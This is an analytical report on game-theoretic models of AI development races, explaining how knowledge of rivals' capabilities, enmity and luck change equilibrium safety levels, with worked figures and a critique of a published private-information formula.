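# What rivals know of each other's capabilities in formal models of AI races

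## Race models and what it means to know a rival's capabilities

If a government publicly took over its country's leading AI project, a rival state would learn that it was behind. The rival might then cut corners on safety to catch up, or it might stop competing for first place. Researchers use formal models of AI races to study choices like this one. The models describe how much safety a company or state gives up to build a powerful AI first, and some include how this depends on what the competitors know about each other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that states that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they discover that they are far apart, or cut safety drastically to win if they discover that they are close.

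There is some discussion in American politics of a government takeover of AI companies. In June 2026, Donald Trump said that the US government might take direct equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Equity stakes fall well short of a takeover, but by October Ackerman (2026) was calling for full nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

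### What a race model is for

A game-theoretic model is a simplified description of a situation in which each party's result depends on what all the parties, called "players", choose. The modeller specifies who the players are, what they can do, what they know when they act and how much they value each outcome, then works out which combinations of choices would be stable. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) apply this method to a ban on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields). They caution that the method identifies which outcomes are stable given the incentives the modeller has written in, and does not predict what the other side will do.

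A race model is therefore a poor forecasting tool. It is useful because it makes assumptions explicit and lets a reader change one of them, such as what rivals know, while keeping the rest fixed. But race models leave out a lot. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the US-China race, acknowledges two omissions. It has only two players, although private companies and smaller states may also be in the race. It also assumes that both players learn about safety at the same rate and can't influence that rate, although real developers decide how much to spend on safety research.

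### The parts that the models share

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In its model, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a *capability*, c, which is how far its resources and skill carry it before it gains anything by skimping on precautions. Each team also chooses a *safety level*, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins.

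The subtraction represents the trade-off between safety and speed, since each unit of precaution lowers a team's score by one unit. How much that matters depends on the spread of capabilities. Armstrong and his co-authors draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by being reckless, but when μ is small, a little recklessness can change the ranking. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, interprets μ as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

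Other models express the trade-off differently. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. In the model by Roussel and his co-authors, a state either pauses, with a safety level of 1, or races, with a safety level of 0.85, which represents a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They justify limiting states to two options by arguing that governments tend to choose between policies rather than make fine adjustments.

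Unlike an ordinary patent race, these races can end in a disaster that harms every competitor. In the Armstrong model, the winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing, including careful teams that lost. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago account of the Bueno de Mesquita model for general readers, likewise describes a catastrophe that affects a firm whether or not the firm caused it, and even if it had stayed out of the market. Each competitor therefore has a stake in its rivals' precautions as well as its own.

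How much a team has at stake depends on *enmity*, written e, which is how much it loses when a rival succeeds. Armstrong and his co-authors give a team a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds first. A team therefore does not mind who wins when e = 0, and sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Roussel and his co-authors, however, argue that a loss of control over AI could be far worse than submission to a rival power, so they set no limit on how bad it can be. The choice of scale affects any argument that laggards will act desperately, since a state that sees defeat and disaster as equally bad has little reason to be careful once it is losing.

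### Stable outcomes

In most race models, the predicted outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a two-player race. In each round, a player develops either safely, which moves it forward one step, or unsafely, which moves it forward one and a half steps. The table shows the player's earnings for the round.

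| | Rival develops safely | Rival develops unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Player develops safely** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player develops unsafely** | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe development earns 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. Each player therefore does better by developing unsafely whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium of a single round is for both to develop unsafely. The game resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who pursue their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, except that here two unsafe players earn more in the round than two safe ones. The drawback of unsafe development comes at the end of the race, when a player who finishes first or ties for first risks a setback. This setback does not affect the loser, unlike the disaster in the other models.

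A game can also have more than one equilibrium. Roussel and his co-authors give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is stable. Two AI developers are in the same position if each would stop when the other stops and carry on when the other carries on. Their incentives alone do not determine which outcome they reach.

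In the Armstrong model a team can choose any safety level between 0 and 1, so at an equilibrium neither team can gain by undercutting the other. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. The first is the *leader*, the second is the *laggard*, and the *gap* between them, written Δ, is 0.3. Let enmity be 0.5. If both take full precautions, their scores are −0.2 and −0.5. The leader is certain to win and receives 1, while the laggard receives 0.5. If the laggard lowers its safety level to 0.6, its score rises to −0.1 and it wins. Its AI works with probability 0.6, so its expected payoff is 0.6, up from 0.5. The leader's expected payoff drops to 0.3 (half of 0.6), which gives it reason to respond. By lowering its own safety level to 0.85, it retakes the lead with a score of −0.05. The laggard can now expect 0.425, but it would get 0.5 by cutting its safety level to 0.5 and overtaking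 again. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest that real teams might approach an equilibrium in this way, each lowering its safety level a little in response to the other.

This arithmetic depends on each team knowing the other's capability. A laggard that did not know the leader's capability was 0.8 could not work out how far it had to cut, or even that it was the laggard. For such cases Emery-Xu and his co-authors use a *Bayesian* Nash equilibrium, in which players act on their beliefs about each other's capabilities. Each player follows a rule that gives a safety level for every capability it might turn out to have. The rule must be the best one on average, given the odds of meeting a stronger or weaker rival and the rule that the rival follows. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a team with a capability of 0.5 has an even chance of being ahead of its one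 rival, and a team with 0.8 is ahead four times in five. Each team must choose one safety level to use against any rival it might face.

### Three information cases

Armstrong and his co-authors solve their model three times, changing only what the teams know. Emery-Xu and his co-authors use the same three cases in their model of races between states.

With *no information*, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors say AI researchers in 2013 were in roughly this position, because they knew what resources they had, such as staff and computers, but not how hard AI was or which route led there, and so could not tell how far those resources would carry them. Emery-Xu and his co-authors treat the case as a lower bound on what states know, because a real state probably has at least some understanding of how to build the technology. Since no team has any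 information specific to itself on which to base its choice, all of them choose the same safety level.

With *private information*, each competitor knows its own capability but not its rival's. Emery-Xu and his co-authors consider this the closest match to real races for military technology, in which states keep their progress secret. A competitor can adjust its safety level to its own capability, but it can only guess how far ahead or behind it is.

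With *public information*, all competitors know each other's capabilities, so their safety levels can depend on the gap in capability. Information may become public because states demonstrate their capabilities to deter rivals, or because espionage has made secrets impossible to keep.

These three cases are pure ones, and Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge that the information could instead be "uncertain and fuzzy". One side can also know more than the other. If a takeover happened in full view, the laggard would learn about the leader, but the leader would learn nothing from it about the laggard, which does not quite fit any of the three cases.

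### Knowing where a rival stands and seeing what it does

The three cases all concern a competitor's *standing*, meaning its capability. People who call for transparency between AI developers often want to see a rival's *conduct* instead: whether it has slowed down, stopped or started a new training run. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, if he would support a pause provided that all his rivals joined it. He answered, "I think so." His condition was about what the others would do, so a full list of their capabilities would not have met it. Fortune's (2026) coverage of a July letter on slowing AI development likewise focuses on whether anyone can verify that a slowdown is happening.

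Rivals can know fairly well where a company stands in a race without seeing what it does. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, revealed that the company had delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Competitors can test Anthropic's released models to form a reasonable idea of how good they are, but they have no comparable way to check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, complains that nobody outside the company saw the original start date and nobody outside will see the day training begins. It concedes that Anthropic had also mentioned a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so outsiders have a little more than the company's word. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants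 companies to host embedded evaluators with the kind of access that employees have, which could let the evaluators observe a company's conduct directly.

The Armstrong and Emery-Xu models deal with knowledge of a rival's standing. Each team receives its capability before the race begins and then chooses a safety level once. Even when capabilities are public, no team observes a rival's safety level before choosing its own, so it has to infer that level from the rival's incentives. The mathematics solves directly for the equilibrium. The account of teams undercutting each other step by step is an interpretation of that result, and in practice such undercutting would require teams to notice, or at least suspect, each other's cuts to safety.

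*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two identical firms that advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. While both are running, their capabilities are equal, so neither can have a hidden lead. However, a firm may not know whether its rival has stopped. "Transparency" in this paper means how quickly news of a stop arrives, after a *monitoring lag* of random length. Fudenberg and Koh remark that observability does not arise in the Armstrong model because the race there is static. That is correct for observing rivals' conduct, but the model's comparison between private and public information is entirely about what teams can observe of each other's capabilities.

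Conduct can also come to light in other ways. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds, and an unsafe team risks exposure in each one. If it is exposed, nobody adopts its products and it earns nothing for that round. The penalty comes from the market and does not require the rival to respond.

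The distinction between a competitor's standing and its conduct is not sharp, because its standing is partly the result of its past conduct. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can vary their speed at every moment, and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. The paper studies *pacing*, in which firms limit the growth of their capabilities to the speed of safety work. In one version, a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them after a fixed lag, so a rival learns late both where the firm stands and that it has sped up.

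Race models lead to different conclusions about transparency partly because some vary what rivals know about each other's position in the race, while others vary how soon rivals see each other's actions. If a government publicly took over an AI project, the takeover could reveal a good deal about the project's position but still leave a rival state guessing whether the government meant to press ahead with the project or slow it down.

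## The first model, in which more information raises the risk

Roussel and colleagues credit Armstrong and colleagues with the first formal account of how competing AI developers lower each other's safety. The journal *AI and Society* published a version of the Armstrong report in 2016. The report's most surprising result, which appears in the abstract, is that danger increases the more the teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. Armstrong and colleagues treat this as an *information hazard*, which the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *AI race* defines as a risk arising from the spread of true information.

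The report's formulas support a narrower claim than the one in its abstract. For a particular pair of rivals, they can even support the opposite claim.

### How teams choose their safety levels

In all three information cases, a team weighs the same gain against the same loss. If it lowers its safety level by a small amount, ε, it becomes slightly more likely to win, but its AI also becomes slightly more likely to cause a disaster, including in races it would have won anyway. Winning with safety level s is worth s, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so moving from second place to first is worth the difference, es. At an equilibrium, the gain (the extra chance of winning multiplied by es) equals the loss (ε multiplied by the team's existing chance of winning).

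With no information, all n teams choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. Because capabilities spread evenly over a range of length μ, a cut of ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. The gain is therefore εes/μ and the loss is ε/n. These are equal when

s = μ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. A commenter in *A model of AI development*, a 2013 online discussion of the report, suspected that this zero was only an approximation, because the derivation ignores terms smaller than ε. A direct check suggests that it is exact. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, a team that takes full precautions wins half the time, so its expected utility is 0.5. If it alone drops to a safety level of 0.8, it wins 59.5 percent of the time, but its AI then works only 80 percent of the time, so its expected utility falls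 to 0.476. The zero does depend on another simplification, the assumption that full precautions rule out disaster.

With private information, a team can adjust to its own capability, x. Stronger teams take more precautions but still finish with higher scores, so the most capable team always wins. A team with capability x therefore wins if all n − 1 rivals have less, which happens with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. How much it gains from a small cut depends on how closely the scores bunch together. Since stronger teams give up more of their advantage for safety, scores lie closer together than capabilities do, and a small cut overtakes more rivals. Armstrong and his co-authors include this effect through s′, the rate at which safety rises with capability. After cancelling, the balance of gain and loss is e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′), and the solution is

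s = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a ceiling of 1. For two teams this is x/(1 + e). A weak team takes few precautions because it will probably lose, and its precautions matter only if it wins. Stronger teams know that weak ones will behave like this, and they cut their own safety in response.

With public information, the laggard can work out exactly what it would take to win. If the leader's safety level is s, the laggard has to go just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the laggard, while staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when

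s = Δ/e.

If the leader took more precautions than this, the laggard would find it worthwhile to overtake. If the gap is at least as large as the enmity, e, the leader can take full precautions. In the earlier example, the teams had capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, and they kept undercutting each other. Here they settle with the leader's precautions at 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent risk of disaster. When there are more than two teams, Δ is the gap between the top two.

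The leader still wins, so the laggard never gets to use its own AI, however unsafe it is. The laggard makes the race dangerous in this model by frightening the leader into taking fewer precautions.

### Risk averaged over all races

The overall risk is an average over every set of capabilities that the teams might draw. Armstrong and his co-authors show it as curves. The percentages in this table, which are for two teams, were calculated for this report from their formulas, as were the other worked figures in this section.

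| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 8 | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When enmity is 1, each step towards more information raises the risk or leaves it unchanged, which is consistent with the abstract. But when enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge in the body of the report, but not in the abstract, that public information can be safer when enmity and μ are both low. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* includes this exception when it repeats the result, but Roussel and his co-authors omit it from their summary.

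Enmity matters so much here because it affects the two cases unequally. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, a leader who knows the gap can double its safety level, since Δ/e doubles. A team that knows only its own capability raises its level by only a third, from x/2 to x/1.5. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer when μ is below about 1.67, and private information is safer when μ is above it.

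Private information becomes safer than public information at high μ because its risk falls faster as μ grows. Under private information, a winner takes risks only if its own capability is low, and a team with low capability wins only if every other team's capability is low too. The chance that one team draws a low capability is proportional to 1/μ, so the chance that all n teams do is proportional to 1/μⁿ. Under public information, a leader of any capability takes risks if the next team is close behind. Only that one gap has to be small, so the probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/μ. In the table, doubling μ from 4 to 8 cuts private risk to a quarter and public risk to about half.

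With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk under private information from about 5 percent to 4 percent, because five teams are less likely to all be weak. Under public information, the same change raises the risk from 12 percent to 27 percent, because another team is more likely to be close behind the leader.

Armstrong and his co-authors cautiously suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when capability and enmity are both low, and to keep it to themselves when either is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need. *AI race* adds that the result itself could encourage a culture of secrecy among teams that hear that ignorance is safer. This concern was plausible, since one commenter in *A model of AI development* looked forward to citing the report whenever people complained that MIRI, an AI safety research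 organisation, was too secretive.

### What happens when one gap comes to light

These averages show whether it would be better on the whole for teams to see each other's capabilities, judged before the race, when no one knows what those capabilities will be. A government takeover would instead reveal something about a particular leader and laggard with a particular gap between them, and the effect on risk could be far from the average.

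Suppose two teams have e = 1 and μ = 2, and the leader's capability is 1.6. Under private information, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, so the risk is 20 percent. The laggard's capability doesn't affect this choice, because the leader doesn't know it. Now suppose that both teams learn the gap in capability before they choose.

- If the laggard is at 0.6, the gap is 1. The leader can take full precautions without any danger of losing, and the risk falls from 20 percent to 0.
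- If the laggard is at 1.4, the gap is 0.2. The leader can keep its place only by cutting its safety level to 0.2, and the risk rises from 20 percent to 80 percent.

Revealing the gap makes the race safer if the laggard has less than half the leader's capability, and more dangerous if it has more. Here the leader's capability is 1.6, so the threshold is 0.8. The laggard's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.6, so revealing the gap is as likely to lower the risk as to raise it.

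Yet the average risk for such a leader still rises, from 20 percent to about 31 percent, because safety has a ceiling. Once the gap reaches 1, the leader is taking full precautions and a bigger lead cannot reduce the risk further, so a laggard at 0.1 makes the race no safer than one at 0.6. Learning that the laggard is far behind can at most remove the existing 20 percent risk, whereas learning that it is close can add up to 80 percentage points. The "curse of too much information", as the report calls it, therefore comes from a minority of very dangerous close races. It gives no reason to expect harm from revealing a lead that is known to be large.

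It also matters whether developers decide before or after they learn the gap. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines this for an agreement in which AI developers promise to donate much of any extremely large profits. The winner would keep less, so losing would matter less, which has the same effect as lower enmity. Developers who decide whether to sign before they know the gap have to judge by the average race. If they learn first that the gap is small, a leader that doesn't think too badly of the causes receiving the money has good reason to sign, because the agreement lets it take more precautions without losing its place. A leader with a wide gap already takes full precautions, so signing would only cost it money. The paper concludes that developers who sign early would have no incentive to leave later. That seems right for close races, but a leader that discovered it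 was far ahead would have a reason to leave.

Revealing a gap is also different from narrowing it, although the same event could do both. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that openness about source code and science could make the race closer, but said that openness about capability would only "possibly" do so. Shared code makes developers more equal, and he worried that a leader in a tight race could no longer pause for, say, six months to finish its safety work, because a less careful developer might overtake it. In the Armstrong model, a leak that raised the laggard's capability from 0.6 to 1.4 would raise the risk from 0 to 80 percent if both teams knew about it. A takeover that showed the world how far ahead a project was, but gave away none of its methods, would not have this effect.

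### Objections to the model

Some critics in online discussions of the report question whether it has much to do with AI. In *AI arms race*, a discussion from 2017, one commenter pointed out that "AI" could be replaced with bioengineering or a "super death ray of doom" without changing the mathematics. Someone replied that AI is unusual because a safe winner gains everything and an unsafe one ruins everyone. The first commenter thought this described a plague or a superweapon just as well. The other conceded that the model could fit many problems, but still suspected that it fitted AI more naturally than most, since coming second in a nuclear arms race, for example, is "not so bad". Armstrong and his co-authors present the model as one of technology races in general, so this isn't much of an objection to the result, but it does mean that the case for applying the model to AI has to come from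 evidence about AI.

A more serious objection, from a commenter in *A model of AI development*, is that the report counts what a developer gains by skimping on safety but not the harm to its reputation when people hear about its accidents and security failures. The commenter argued that a modeller can choose the result by choosing which factors to include. Others replied that the powerful can manage their reputations without behaving any better, and one noted that the Soviet Union kept the Chernobyl disaster out of its domestic news for three days. Concern for reputation would probably raise safety levels in all three information cases, but only as far as outsiders can find out what precautions a developer takes. A secretive state project might face little of this pressure.

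Another participant doubted that a company would understand which precautions it needed. The company might let its researchers work without safeguards because it believed a separate team with emergency switches had the risk under control. In the model, a team that chooses a safety level of 0.8 has an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If teams overestimate how safe their precautions make them, the true risk is higher than the formulas give, and a leader comfortably ahead might stop short of full precautions without realising it.

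Roussel and his co-authors set no limit on how bad a disaster can be, which they argue allows for outcomes in which a state prefers to pause. The Armstrong scale can also represent a disaster far worse than defeat, because enmity measures how bad losing is compared with disaster. If a disaster is ten times as bad as losing, enmity is 0.1. The leader at 1.6 can then take full precautions even with a laggard at 1.4, since the gap of 0.2 is larger than the enmity, and revealing the gap does no harm. The scale can't represent a rival so hated that its victory would be worse than a disaster. The 80 percent figure therefore depends on an extreme assumption, that both sides see defeat as no better than catastrophe. Roussel and his co-authors still find that the temptation to cut corners is strongest when two states are nearly level, so the danger of a small gap doesn't depend on the details of the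 Armstrong model.

The worked example also assumes that teams have fixed capabilities and choose a safety level only once. A leader with a capability of 1.6 can cut its safety level from 0.8 to 0.2 after learning of a close rival only if it hasn't yet settled on its precautions. If most of its safety work is already complete, the news may come too late to raise the risk much. The model doesn't allow capabilities to change either, though a laggard that learns it is behind might spend more on catching up. A commenter in *A model of AI development* wondered about a version with several rounds, in which each team's decisions would reveal something about its capabilities. Private information would then gradually become public, even without announcements.

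In *AI arms race*, a participant used the model's single choice to question the report's claim that knowing one's own capability raises the risk. A developer's leaders might spend much more on safety once they came to believe that their own work was close to being dangerous, so this knowledge could make the race safer. The participant thought that this left the claim about knowing *other* teams' capabilities untouched. That second claim matters more for a takeover. The model's safest case is the one with no information, in which teams don't even know their own capability, but a government deciding how openly to take over a project can't choose it, because the project's staff already know roughly what it can do. The government can only choose between something like private information and something like public information, and the model gives no general answer about which is safer.

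The model assumes that the team with the highest score wins for certain, an assumption that Emery-Xu and colleagues single out as "strong". This makes small gaps so dangerous. When a leader at 1.6 faces a laggard at 1.4, even a tiny advantage in score decides the race, so the leader has to give up most of its precautions to stay in front. If luck also played a part, a small cut in safety would only slightly raise the chance of winning, while still adding to the risk of disaster.

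## Adding luck, which can make public knowledge safer

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the Armstrong model, with two states as the competitors, but the state with the lower score can now win by luck. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published their paper online in November 2023.

The paper's main conclusion is that public information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information only when luck matters little. That would be encouraging for a government considering openly taking over an AI project. Luck makes close races much safer in this model, but the comparison between public and private information relies on a formula that appears to be wrong.

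### How luck enters the race

A state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety level, as in the Armstrong model. If two states have performances k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

Here exp(z) means 2.718… raised to the power z, and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. If the first state's performance is 0.2 higher than the second's, it wins 60 percent of the time when m is 2 and 98 percent when m is 20. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss whatever the states do. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, which is the Armstrong rule.

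The case for including luck is that research depends partly on chance. *Information in risky technology races*, an August 2022 forum post in which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager summarise their work, gives an example from the race for the atomic bomb. Soviet scientists, who were behind in the race, discovered that graphite would slow down neutrons but failed to apply the discovery, and Enrico Fermi later became the first to use graphite for this purpose.

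Luck reduces the benefit of cutting safety. If two states perform equally well and one lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 5 percentage points when m is 20, but by only half a point when m is 2. The extra risk of disaster if it wins is the same in both cases. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher in a perfectly decisive race than in one close to a coin toss. In their simulations, risk rises steeply with m, then falls slightly once m is above about 20.

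### What states do in each information case

With no information, both states choose the same safety level:

s = μ / (2e[F(μ) − F(0)]),

with a ceiling of 1. The term in square brackets is the probability that a state's capability, after adding the difference between its luck and its rival's, still lies between 0 and μ. Without luck this probability is 1 and the formula reduces to Armstrong's μ/(2e). The more luck matters, the smaller the probability becomes and the more precautions states take. The paper's main illustration uses μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. With these values the safety level is 0.8 without luck, 0.93 when m is 7 and 1 when m is 4.

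With private information, more capable states take more precautions, as they do in the Armstrong model. The paper's formula is

s(x) = [the integral of F(c)ᵉ from −∞ to x] / F(x)ᵉ,

again with a ceiling of 1, where x is the state's capability. This is the formula that seems to contain a mistake.

With public information, there is no general formula for the safety level in terms of the gap. However, when e = 1 the balance of gain and loss leads to a simple rule. If a state wins with probability P, a small cut of ε in its safety level raises that probability by mεP(1 − P). Each unit of probability is worth s, so the gain is mεP(1 − P)s. The loss is εP, because the cut only matters if the state wins. Setting the two equal gives

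s = 1 / (m × the rival's chance of winning).

A state that is likely to lose therefore takes few precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this is also true without luck, when the laggard's safety level is 1 − e times the leader's. If e = 1, the laggard takes no precautions, but it does no harm because it never wins. Luck gives it a chance of winning, so its lack of precautions can cause harm.

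The leader from the previous section, with a capability of 1.6 and an enmity of 1, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose both sides know the gap and m is 4.

- If the laggard is at 1.4, the leader's safety level is 0.58 and the laggard's is 0.44. The laggard wins 43 percent of the time, and the overall risk of disaster is 48 percent. Without luck it was 80 percent.
- If the laggard is at 0.6, the leader takes full precautions and the laggard's safety level is 0.32. The laggard wins 22 percent of the time, and the risk is 15 percent. Without luck it was zero.

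Luck makes the close race safer because small cuts in safety no longer decide who wins. It makes the uneven race more dangerous because the reckless laggard sometimes wins, but this result depends heavily on enmity. If enmity (e) were 0.5 instead of 1, the laggard at 0.6 would choose a safety level of about 0.76 and the risk would be about 1 percent.

### Why disclosure could help or hurt

Disclosure has two opposing effects in the paper. States relax if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, m. In their illustration, public information is riskier than private information when m is above about 6, and safer below that.

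They attribute the switch to how quickly states become more careful as m falls. Two closely matched states that know each other's capabilities end up with almost equal performance, so luck quickly reduces the temptation to make tiny cuts to safety. If e = 0.9, two equally capable states take no precautions in a perfectly decisive race, but choose a safety level of 0.32 when m is 7 and 0.56 when m is 4.

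States with only private information don't know whether their rival is close. The paper estimates that without luck the winner typically leads by about μ/6 in performance, which is too much for a tiny cut in safety to overcome. A little luck should therefore barely change how much a cut helps, so states would raise their safety levels more slowly than under public information.

Even on the paper's figures, the difference in risk between private and public information is small. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the same work, gives the average safety levels on either side of the switch. These correspond to a risk of 36 percent with private information and 31 percent with public information when m is 4, and 45 percent and 47 percent when m is 7. Without luck, the two cases are almost exactly tied at 49 percent,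 so a modest change in either curve could move the switch a long way or remove it.

### A problem with the private-information formula

The formula for private information gives the wrong safety level when μ is almost zero. All states then have practically the same capability and know it, so the information case should make no difference. With e = 1, the rules for no information and public information both give a safety level of 2/m, but the private formula gives about 1.39/m, which makes states look more reckless than they would be.

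The mistake seems to be that the proof adds luck too early. In the game, states choose their safety levels before luck helps to decide who wins. The proof adds luck to the rival's capability first, and the rival then chooses its safety level as if it knew the total. The 2022 draft had a similar problem in its formula for no information, which gives 3/m in the same test. The published paper corrects that formula but leaves the one for private information unchanged.

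The table compares the risks for μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. The published-formula and public figures for m = 4 and m = 7 come from Emery and colleagues. Their draft labels these figures e = 0.2, which appears to be a mistake, since e = 0.9 reproduces the public figure for m = 4. The other figures are new calculations. The recalculated private figures come from an approximate numerical solution in which luck takes effect after states have chosen.

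| Decisiveness (m) | No information | Private, published formula | Private, recalculated | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 23% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | 38% | 47% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

The recalculated figures show that private information is safer at both levels of decisiveness, by 8 or 9 percentage points, with no sign of a switch at m = 6. Risk falls only slightly faster under public information, by 16 points between m = 7 and m = 4, compared with 15 under private information. The argument about typical gaps fails because a state with private information considers every rival it might face, including those close enough for a small cut to matter.

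In the Armstrong model, public information is still safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low, and that result doesn't use the faulty formula. But the paper's example no longer supports the idea that luck gives public information an advantage. Luck might still have that effect at other values of μ and enmity, though finding them would require a corrected formula for private information.

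The correction matters for a government that is deciding whether to reveal a lead. In the earlier example of a leader at 1.6, with μ = 2, e = 1 and m = 4, the leader takes full precautions before disclosure because it knows it is probably ahead. Disclosure raises the risk from about 5 percent to 15 percent if the laggard is at 0.6, and from about 2 percent to 48 percent if it is at 1.4. Revealing the wide gap removed the risk altogether in the model without luck, but here the leader was already as careful as it could be. Disclosure therefore mainly affects the laggard, which learns how poor its chances are and lowers its safety level from about 0.53 to 0.32. This result is for the most hostile rivals the model allows, and it assumes that the laggard keeps racing.

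Emery-Xu and colleagues' comparison with the Armstrong model also contains a misprint. They give a formula for the value of μ above which public information is riskier when luck plays no part. Both the journal version and an August 2023 manuscript cube the term (e + 1), but working through the Armstrong formulas shows that it should be squared. For an enmity of 0.5, the printed formula gives a threshold of 2.42, while the squared version gives the 1.67 found in the previous section. Even the squared version applies only when μ is at least 1 + e.

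### Why ignorance of one's own capability is safer

Emery-Xu and colleagues also conclude that the no-information case is never riskier than the private-information case. They argue that a state with no knowledge of its own capability has an even chance of being the laggard, so it can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Its rival is equally unsure, so neither has much reason to cut them.

The reason is easiest to see without luck. With no information, no state knows its own capability, and each chooses a safety level of μ/(2e). With private information, the strongest possible state chooses μ/(1 + e), and all the others choose less. Since enmity, e, is at most 1, 2e can't be larger than 1 + e, so even the strongest possible state chooses a safety level no higher than the one every state chooses with no information.

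The paper's proof for races with luck uses the faulty private formula, so it doesn't establish the result in general. In the table, the ranking still holds by a wide margin after the correction. The 2022 draft also claimed that races with no information are never riskier than races with public information, but supported this only with graphs for a few values of enmity and μ. The published paper drops that claim.

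### Is the race to build AI decisive?

Nobody can observe m directly, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to quantify. As a proxy, they use how certain the competitors are about the path ahead. Competitors who expect rapid progress, or who agree on the main technical quantities, probably believe that extra effort will reliably improve their position. For example, Emery-Xu and colleagues treat falling uncertainty about how much uranium an atomic bomb would need as a sign of rising decisiveness in the race to build one.

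This proxy does not distinguish certainty that a technology will work from certainty about who will get it first. Two AI developers might agree that a given amount of computing power will produce a very powerful system within two years, yet be so evenly matched that a late chip delivery decides the race. Decisiveness would then be low despite their certainty about the path. A developer might also have no idea when such a system will arrive but be confident that whoever has the most computing power will build it. A better measure would be how well developers' resources and effort predict which of them reaches the next milestone first.

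The 2022 draft discusses AI in more detail than the published paper, which is about military technologies in general. Emery and colleagues reason that decisiveness is high if developers can reach transformative AI by applying known algorithms with more computing power, especially if new abilities appear suddenly at a certain scale. It is low if success depends on finding an unknown algorithm among very many possibilities. On this view, an unpredictable breakthrough could be safer than steady progress, because nobody can be confident that cutting corners on safety will help them win.

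That is plausible for decisiveness alone, but scaling could also affect μ. If one state has far more computing power than another, the state with less may not be able to catch up by skipping safety tests, however predictable the returns to computing power are. Evidence that AI advances through scaling is therefore not enough to judge how dangerous the race is. We also need to know how far apart the competitors are and how much speed they gain by skimping on safety.

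In their forum post, Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that leading AI labs regularly published results about their capabilities but still invested significantly in safety, contrary to what they think the Armstrong model predicts. They attribute this investment to uncertainty about the path of development. But the Armstrong model also allows for high safety between close rivals if enmity is low, so the labs might have invested in safety because they did not much mind losing. The labs' behaviour in 2022 is also weak evidence about a later race between governments.

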